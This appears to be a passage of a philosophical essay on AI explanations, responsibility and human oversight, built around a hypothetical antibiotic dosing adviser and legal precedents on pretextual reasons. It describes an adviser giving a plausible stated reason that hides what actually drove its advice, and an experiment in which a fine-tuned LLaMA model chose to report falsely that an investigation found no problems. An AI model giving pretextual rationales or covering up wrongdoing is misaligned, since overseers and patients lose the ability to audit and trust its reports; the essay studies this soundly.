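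This is a good argument against judging an adviser by its accuracy alone, but a weaker one for requiring explanations. Buijsman acknowledges that the usual explanation tools, such as those that rank the factors behind an output, have made little or no difference to how well people rely on a system. A few explanations designed to make a particular task easier to check did help. He also accepts that if an opaque system still produces better results despite these problems, those results are a reason to use it.

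His solution is to change what the machine does so that a person can explain the final decision without mentioning the machine. He describes a system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that suggests which tests to run next instead of diagnosing it. Doctors base the diagnosis on the test results. At an insurance company, a system could approve straightforward claims and send the rest to an employee, who would decide without seeing its assessment. Everyone whose claim failed could then get an explanation from the person who rejected it.

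The dosing adviser could work the same way. If it wrote "check the creatinine and look for interacting medicines", the pharmacist would choose the dose based on what she found. This would take her longer, and the adviser could still mislead her by leaving out the one test that mattered.

### Can a machine's explanation give science public reasons?

Scientists face a similar problem when they build on each other's results. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from the common view that scientists need to trust their colleagues, not just rely on them, and that only someone who can be held accountable can be trusted in this sense. Nobody fully understands how an opaque AI system reaches its results, so nobody can take informed responsibility for them.

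In a 2024 reply to Peters, which Peters quotes, Koskinen argues that explanation methods don't solve this problem. They don't provide justificatory reasons, she says, because researchers still can't check whether a system's classifications are morally and socially acceptable. Her argument is most convincing when a classification involves a value judgement. Suppose a research team counts abusive messages. A human assistant can say whether she included jokes between friends, and others can object to her choice. A neural network may have sorted the messages by a standard that no one on the team would defend.

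Peters replies that scientists' minds are opaque too. A neuroradiologist might support a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease by pointing to plaques on a scan and citing her training and past accuracy. Colleagues accept these as reasons, though neither she nor they can rule out that something else influenced her. Developers can offer similar support for an image classifier's output by highlighting the region that seems to have mattered, then masking it to see whether the classification changes.

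Peters doesn't think reliability is enough. He also wants experts to validate and monitor the system, and its explanations to be sufficiently faithful. He thinks trust comes in degrees, and worries that Koskinen's view would let developers use opacity as an excuse to deny responsibility for their systems' conclusions. *Of opaque oracles* offers AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as another counterexample to her view. Biologists can compare its predictions with shapes they have measured.

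Peters is right that a demand for full transparency would disqualify human scientists as well. But much of the support in his example comes from masking the region, not from the explanation. The equivalent test for the dosing adviser is to remove the doctor's remark and ask again. Koskinen's worry about values also remains, because every dose balances the risk of leaving an infection untreated against the risk of poisoning the patient, and a high accuracy score doesn't show how the adviser weighs those risks. The hospital can set that balance itself and publish it, so that doctors and patients can object to it.

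### Making the machine's reason your own

Someone still has to answer for each dose. The pharmacist could vouch for the adviser's justification, as Sparrow and Flenady would require, by answering for it as her own. Buijsman's test is a useful start. She should be able to tell a doctor why she lowered the dose without saying that the adviser told her to.

Signing the adviser's text wouldn't achieve this. Before "kidney function is reduced" becomes her own reason, she should meet four conditions:

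- She has confirmed the fact, by checking that the blood test is recent and belongs to this patient.
- She knows why it matters, because she understands how the antibiotic leaves the body and what the hospital's rule is.
- She has looked for anything that outweighs or undercuts it, such as a severe infection or a medicine that raises creatinine.
- She would restore the usual dose if the kidneys turned out to be healthy.

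The last condition rules out a pharmacist who checked everything but would have followed the adviser anyway. The conditions don't require a pharmacist to redo the laboratory's work. She can rely on its report, as any pharmacist would, but she is then responsible for doing so.

| Version | Can she adopt the stated reason? | What she can answer for | What she still can't explain |
|---|---|---|---|
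| A: misread blood test | No, because the laboratory report contradicts it | Rejecting the advice | Why the adviser misread the figure |
| B: unconfirmed interaction | Not as an established fact | Acting on the adviser's record and the risks of each dose | Whether the interaction exists |
| C: doctor's remark | Yes | Lowering the dose for this patient | Why the adviser recommended it |

In version B, she could honestly tell the doctor, "I couldn't confirm the interaction, but the adviser is usually right about this kind of drug, and a slightly lower dose is safe for this infection." If she has evidence for both claims, that is her own reason. It would be misleading to write in the patient's record only that the two drugs interact.

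Suppose she meets all four conditions and the patient still comes to harm. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that people who oversee AI agents can be answerable even when they aren't at fault, meaning that they owe a justification or an excuse. Overseers justify a decision by showing that it was right on the evidence. They offer an excuse when they admit that something was wrong but show that blame would be unfair, perhaps because they couldn't reasonably have known about it.

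The philosopher David Shoemaker has objected that people can't be answerable for harm they had no chance to foresee. Baum and colleagues reply that an overseer had an earlier chance to take precautions against that kind of harm. This reply works well for someone who controls the precautions, but less well for a pharmacist who didn't choose the adviser, test it or set her own workload. If she gets forty recommendations in a shift and each takes five minutes to check, she needs more than three hours to check them all. A hospital that gives her one hour and requires forty signatures is practising what Baum and colleagues call "oversight theatre".

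They don't think responsibility is a fixed amount to divide, so holding the pharmacist answerable wouldn't make anyone else less answerable. The hospital could still have to answer for her workload. If the adviser ignored reasonable instructions, its maker would have to answer for that.

When an AI system acts by itself, people can't adopt each of its reasons. For these systems, Baum and colleagues propose that people specify in advance the purposes, the limits, the relevant considerations and the conditions for handing a decision back. The hospital could let the adviser change doses overnight by up to a quarter, but require it to call a pharmacist about any severe infection or unconfirmed interaction. The chief pharmacist would then be responsible for these rules and for inspecting the results, but not for having weighed every dose. If she noticed that reductions often followed doctors'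 remarks, she could revise the rules. Baum and colleagues think people shouldn't deploy a high-risk system if nobody can inspect or correct it in this way.

### Reasons given too late or for show

Courts have long had to decide whether to accept reasons that an official supplied afterwards or didn't act on. SEC v. Chenery (1943) concerned managers who had bought their company's preferred shares during a reorganisation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them exchange the shares on the same terms as other investors, saying that earlier court rulings required this. The Supreme Court disagreed about those rulings. The Commission's lawyers also defended the order on the basis of the Commission's experience, but the Court would judge it only on the grounds the Commission had used at the time. The Commission later relied on its experience to reach the same result, and the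 Court upheld that decision in 1947.

The Chenery rule exists because Congress gave the decision to the Commission, not to its lawyers or to judges. The hospital gave the decision about the dose to the pharmacist, so the rule fits her better than it fits the adviser, even though an after-the-fact justification from the adviser resembles the lawyers' argument. If she follows the advice without thinking and asks the adviser the next day for reasons to put in the record, those aren't the reasons she acted on.

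Department of Commerce v. New York (2019) is closer to version C. The commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, saying that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Supreme Court accepted that the evidence could support adding the question. But the records showed that Ross had wanted the question since early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. The Court concluded that his stated reason was contrived and sent the decision back to his department. It also said that officials may have unstated reasons besides their stated ones, and that judges should rarely inquire into motives.

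So a reason can be good enough to support a decision and still fail because it is a pretext. Judges can't review a decision properly if the reasons they are given are only for show, and neither can a hospital reviewing its adviser. The comparison fails on intention, because Ross's staff arranged the request, while the adviser may mention kidneys simply because medical writing usually does. To find the real reason, the Court could also read emails and memos, but the hospital has to run experiments.

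European law gives people more direct rights. According to Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR*, the EU's data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), after a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

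The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible story about some other procedure, so the adviser's explanation in version C wouldn't meet this standard. Changing the blood test and the doctor's remark would come closer to meeting it. But a credit check usually uses a limited set of data, whereas a language model can respond to any phrase in its prompt, so nobody could list all the changes that would matter. The rule also covers only fully automated decisions, so it wouldn't apply to a dose if the pharmacist really makes the decision.

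Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers some decisions that people help make. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation using a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and for the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this right applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, on which the article depends, until December 2027 at the latest.

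The article covers listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so it may well not apply to a dosing adviser. Even if it did, the hospital could comply in version C by saying that the adviser had suggested a lower dose and the pharmacist had confirmed that the patient's kidneys were weak. The hospital would be describing the decision truthfully, but could leave out the doctor's remark.

### A ground for approval or evidence about the adviser?

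A suspect's alibi can be useful to a detective even if it is false. A true alibi is a reason to let the suspect go. If witnesses show that he invented it, the detective loses that reason but learns something about him, although the lie doesn't prove that he is guilty. In R v Lucas (1981), the English Court of Appeal warned that people also lie out of shame or to strengthen a true defence, and required independent proof that the statement was a lie.

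The chief pharmacist can use the adviser's justifications in the same two ways. "A doctor says the dose looks high" is a poor reason to lower the dose, but it is excellent evidence about the adviser because it points to an influence she can test. In version C, "Kidney function is reduced" is a good reason to lower the dose, but it gives her little evidence about the adviser until an experiment shows that the advice doesn't depend on kidney function. The mismatch is then evidence that the adviser's explanations can hide what determines its advice. She shouldn't infer that the adviser was trying to deceive anyone, because it may not have known the truth and chosen to conceal it, as the suspect did.

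Nguyen and colleagues tested whether a model's rationales can reveal how it was trained. They further trained three small models either on everyday norms about fairness or on self-interested versions of those norms that another model had written. They then gave the models dilemmas, such as whether to reveal that executives had interfered in a decision. A LLaMA model trained on the self-interested norms chose to report that an investigation had found no problems, and justified this by the need to avoid damaging the company's reputation.

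Two of the researchers classified a sample of 180 LLaMA rationales, about 20 for each combination of training and instructions. Without special instructions, 85% of the rationales from the model with self-interested training appealed to self-interest. For the original model, the figure was about 20%. If an auditor initially thought it equally likely that she had either model, one self-interested rationale would raise the probability of the altered one to

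0.85 ÷ (0.85 + 0.20) ≈ 81%

Two independent rationales of this kind would raise it to about 95%, even if neither accurately described what had caused the model's choice.

But when the researchers instructed the original model to break the norms, 85% of its rationales appealed to self-interest too. An auditor who suspects that someone added such an instruction can't tell from the rationale whether to blame the training or the prompt. And when they instructed the altered model to be honest and fair, all its sampled rationales appealed to moral principles. An auditor who saw only those would have no sign of the self-interested training.

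Detection was also fairly easy in the experiment because the training examples contained self-interested language and the models repeated much of it. A model that had learned to act selfishly while citing noble reasons would be harder to catch. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a forum judges the account an actor gives, not its hidden processes, so a rationale is useful even if it is unfaithful. They are right about its use as evidence, but a forum can also reject an account because it doesn't match what happened, as the census case shows.

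They recommend keeping rationales together with details of a model's training and instructions. For the hospital, this means storing each justification with the full prompt and the model version. If the adviser began to mention doctors' opinions more often after an update, the chief pharmacist could run the old prompts through the new model, with and without the doctors' remarks, to see whether the doses had changed too.
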